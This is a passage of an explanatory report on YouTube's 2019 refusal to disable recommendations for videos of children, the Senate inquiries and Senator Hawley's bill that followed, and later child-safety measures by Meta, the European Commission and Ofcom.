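Little of this was new that day. YouTube listed the limits among updates from "the past several months", along with the comment ban that followed the February scandal and a rule against younger children live-streaming without an adult. It gave a more precise date only for an improvement to its classifier, made "earlier this month", which would help it find more videos that might put minors at risk. The limits on borderline content had begun in January, so YouTube must have extended them to children between then and 3 June.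 It did not say whether it did so before or after the Times contacted it.

The limits applied to tens of millions of videos, so they must have reached far beyond the ones the researchers had found. But YouTube did not explain what a limit involved. The total could have included videos it recommended half as often as well as videos it never recommended.

### The refusal

The researchers had proposed that YouTube stop recommending any videos of children but leave them on the site and in search results. According to the Times, YouTube could already identify such videos automatically. The company refused because recommendations were its biggest source of traffic, and removing recommendations would hurt creators who relied on the clicks. Fisher said on Twitter that YouTube had at first hinted it would agree.

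YouTube attributed 70 per cent of viewing to recommendations, and this figure is the usual measure of that traffic. A family channel that matched this average and had a million views a month would be left with 300,000 if it lost every recommended view. The real loss could be smaller, because some viewers would search for the channel instead, or larger, because many subscribers first find a channel through a recommendation. YouTube gave no separate figure for videos of children, so nobody outside the company can say how much their creators would have lost if it had switched off recommendations for those videos.

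Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, thought the company was protecting its own income. *Senator Hawley Calls Out YouTube for Refusing to Stop Recommending Videos* (Senator Hawley's office, 2019) quotes him as saying that YouTube's model depended on the 70 per cent and that acting would cost it ad revenue. This is compatible with YouTube's explanation, because YouTube shares ad revenue with creators and both would lose money if fewer people watched.

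Neither explanation has much to do with Christiane's daughter, who had no business to lose. A family whose videos normally get a few dozen views loses nothing it wanted if YouTube stops recommending them to strangers.

### Questions from the Senate

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn wrote to Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive. In the letter, which is included in a U.S. Senate hearing record, they asked six questions and wanted answers by 25 June. The most demanding was whether YouTube would disable recommendations for videos involving minors until it could ensure that its systems no longer facilitated the sexualisation and exploitation of children. YouTube would then have had to show that the recommender was safe before turning those recommendations back on.

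The senators also asked whether YouTube did anything to stop videos of minors from being recommended after sexualised ones, and whether it would accept an independent audit. The question about recommendations addressed the central finding, and a company could stop those recommendations without hiding children's videos from everyone else.

The deadline coincided with a Senate hearing on persuasive technology, where Maggie Stanphill testified for Google. Blumenthal asked her what specific steps the company had taken to stop recommending content that sexualised children. Stanphill replied that YouTube now classified such content as borderline, a category that she said included "misinformation and child exploitation content". Blackburn called the answer inadequate.

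The answer was also confusing, because YouTube bans content that exploits children and uses "borderline" for videos that don't break its rules. Stanphill presumably meant the videos of minors in risky situations that YouTube had described in its blog post. She was a user experience director working on digital well-being, and she told another senator that some questions about Google's products were outside her field.

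The same exchange included a figure from Stanphill's prepared remarks, in which she had said that views from recommendations had fallen by more than 50 per cent in the United States for the content covered by the January change. That content was borderline material and harmful misinformation in general, and she gave no figure for videos of children.

Google gave a fuller reply in writing after the hearing. Senator Amy Klobuchar had asked why YouTube declined to turn off recommendations for videos of children when it could identify them automatically. Google did not dispute that it could identify them. It replied that much content featuring children, such as family vlogs and videos with child actors, was not "of interest to bad actors", and that turning off recommendations for all of it would prevent creators from reaching audiences and building businesses. Google considered this step unnecessary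 "when we can adjust for the type of videos that are of concern".

Blumenthal asked in writing why recommended views of harmful content had fallen only by half, and not to zero. Google said it was still extending the January change and wanted to avoid sweeping changes that might affect content its systems "may have a harder time distinguishing" from borderline material. That concern was reasonable, but it weakens the reply to Klobuchar, which relied on the company's ability to pick out the videos that mattered.

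### A switch-off or a risk classifier

Turning off recommendations for videos of children would require software that can tell whether a video shows a child. YouTube's chosen remedy requires software that can also tell whether the video is likely to attract viewers with a sexual interest in children. That is much harder to predict, because the risk comes from the audience.

As an invented example, suppose that 10 million videos show children and that 10,000 of them attract viewers of sexual content. Software used to turn off recommendations of all children's videos detects 98 per cent of them. A classifier meant to pick out only the risky videos catches 90 per cent of the 10,000 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others.

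| Remedy | Risky videos still recommended | Harmless videos affected |
|---|---|---|
| Switch-off | 200 | 9,790,200 |
| Risk classifier | 1,000 | 499,500 |

The classifier misses five times as many risky videos but leaves about 95 per cent of the harmless ones alone. If it caught only half of the risky videos, it would miss 5,000. YouTube has not published the real rates, so it's impossible to say how good a trade-off it made.

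Turning off recommendations of children's home videos would also be easier for outsiders to check than using a risk classifier. Anyone who saw such a video recommended would know that the system had failed. With a classifier, outsiders can't tell whether the software missed a video or YouTube judged it safe.

YouTube could have turned recommendations off by default for videos of children and let creators who wanted an audience apply to restore them. It had already made a similar exception for comments, which some channels could keep if they moderated them. The change would have added work for family creators and YouTube's reviewers, and some parents would have applied without thinking about the risk. But it would have protected families like Christiane's and addressed most of the objection about creators' businesses.

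In *The road to hell is paved with good algorithms*, Kaiser later described the outcome as if the researchers had got what they asked for, writing that YouTube "deactivated its recommendation algorithm when videos included children" and urging platforms to do the same for political content. Google's written answer to Klobuchar contradicts this, since it defends the decision not to turn off recommendations for videos that include children.

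### Senator Hawley's bill

Senator Hawley tried to make turning off these recommendations compulsory. He announced a bill on the same day that Blumenthal and Blackburn sent their letter, according to The Hill's *Lawmakers attack YouTube over platform’s ‘sexualization of children’*. He introduced it on 20 June as S. 1916.

The proposed *Protecting Children from Online Predators Act of 2019* (2019) would have barred services that hosted users' videos from recommending any video, including by playing it automatically after another, if they knew or should have known that it featured a minor. It exempted search results and videos by professional production companies, such as television programmes. They would also have had to ask everyone who uploaded a video whether it featured a minor and, if so, whether they wanted to keep it private.

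Anyone who broke the ban, including a manager with the authority to prevent the violation, could face a fine and up to five years in prison. A court could also impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000 for each time a service unlawfully recommended a video. If half of the 400,000 views of the Rio pool video came from recommendations, the maximum civil penalty for that video would have been $200 million. Failing to ask uploaders about minors could cost up to $10,000 a day.

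*Protecting Children from Online Predators Act*, a summary from Senator Hawley's office, says the bill's ban would apply only to videos that "primarily" featured minors, not to those with minors in the background, but the bill contained no such limit. The summary dates from the week of the Times report, about two weeks before Hawley introduced the bill, so it may describe an earlier draft or a limit that was intended but never written into the bill.

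The difference mattered to the bill's critics, all of whom had ties to the technology industry. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. NetChoice is a trade association, and the Disruptive Competition Project (Project DISCO) is part of another, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Google belonged to both associations. The critics' claims are therefore worth checking against the bill, and some hold up.

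ITIF's *Hawley's Proposal to Protect Children on Social Networks Is a Misfire* argues that platforms would be liable even if a child appeared briefly in the background. The proposal can be read this way because it did not define "features" and allowed liability when an uploader had wrongly said that a video showed no minors. The platform would still have needed to know, or have reason to know, that a minor was in the video. ITIF also objected that the proposal would stop the gaming site Twitch from recommending teenage streamers and TikTok from recommending much of its content. It cited Justin Bieber, who was 12 when a talent manager discovered him through a YouTube recommendation.

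Disruptive Competition Project's *Senate Bill Would Redesign Video Sharing Services* adds that no system can determine perfectly whether somebody is under 18. Because the penalties could include prison, companies would, as a precaution, also stop recommending many videos of young adults. This objection is strong for older teenagers, whom software could easily mistake for adults of 19 or 20, but much weaker for the children in the Times report, who were mostly far younger. A ban limited to children under 13 would have avoided much of the problem without affecting most teenage performers.

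NetChoice said the bill would "suppress all videos featuring minors" and make it hard for high schools and youth groups to promote their activities. "Suppress" is too strong, since the videos would have stayed on the site and in search results. Parents could still have found a school's videos by searching for its name, but search would have been less help to an unknown young musician, whom nobody would look for. Project DISCO also pointed out that the bill exempted traditional entertainment companies, so YouTube could still have recommended a child on a television talent show but not the same child singing at home.

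The bill attracted no cosponsors and died in the Judiciary Committee, as LegiScan's *Protecting Children from Online Predators Act of 2019* (2019) records.

### Policies and rules since 2019

YouTube has kept the approach it chose in 2019. Its *Child safety policy*, as of April 2026, says the company "may" disable features such as comments, live chat and recommendations for permitted videos that depict children or that minors upload. YouTube can therefore turn off recommendations for a particular video or a whole channel, but it does not promise to do so for all such videos. In its principles for young users, YouTube says it uses machine learning to look for videos that may put minors at risk and to limit how often it recommends them.

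The policy also advises parents to use privacy settings and avoid posting videos filmed in bedrooms or bathrooms. The advice is sensible, but it relies on parents to anticipate viewers Christiane had no reason to expect.

Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, has adopted a narrower switch-off that depends on the viewer. *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) says Meta will avoid recommending adult-run accounts that primarily feature children to "potentially suspicious adults", such as people whom teenagers have blocked, and will avoid recommending those adults to the accounts. It also says Meta will make it harder for each to find the other in search. Other viewers can still receive the recommendations, so parents who run popular accounts keep most of their audience.

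This addresses the problem Kaiser's team found more directly than a general limit on risky videos does, because it deals with who is watching. It also avoids guessing at people's sexual interests from innocent viewing, at least where Meta relies on how they have behaved towards teenagers. But someone who only watches and never contacts a child may give Meta no reason for suspicion. The measure also depends on an account mainly showing children, so it could miss a swimming video posted by a parent who mostly posts other things. Meta said it had removed nearly 135,000 Instagram accounts earlier in 2025 for leaving sexualised comments on, or requesting sexual images from, adult-run accounts featuring children under 13. It gave no figures for the effect of the new limits on recommendations.

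Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) go further in one respect than turning off recommendations, because they say that only people a minor has accepted should be able to see the minor's posts by default. They also say that platforms should never suggest a minor's account to adults as a contact, whatever settings the minor chooses. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to judge whether platforms comply with the child-protection duty in the EU's Digital Services Act.

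These protections apply to minors' own accounts and would do little for a child who appears on a parent's channel or uses an account registered to an adult. The Commission also says recommenders should not enable or facilitate crimes against minors. That could cover a recommender that helped an adult find and groom a child, but watching an innocent family video is not in itself a crime.

In Britain, the regulator Ofcom has concentrated on illegal material and contact with children. Ofcom (2026) announced in May that Snap, Meta and Roblox had agreed to new measures against grooming. Snap, for example, will by default block adult strangers from contacting children, according to LBC. This addresses what might happen after a stranger has found a child, but it doesn't stop a recommender from showing the stranger the child's video.

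Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) followed on 16 November. As its title indicates, it concerns abuse material, which does not include ordinary home videos. DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) shows that Ofcom submitted related draft changes to its codes to the government that day.

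Recommenders can still make illegal material easier to find as well. Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, reports in *TikTok* (2026) that its journalists found more than 1,000 videos on TikTok and could not have done so without the platform's algorithm. Its *Historia de un fracaso sistémico* (2026) argues that all 11 functions that European law identifies as key to protecting minors work in abusers' favour on TikTok.
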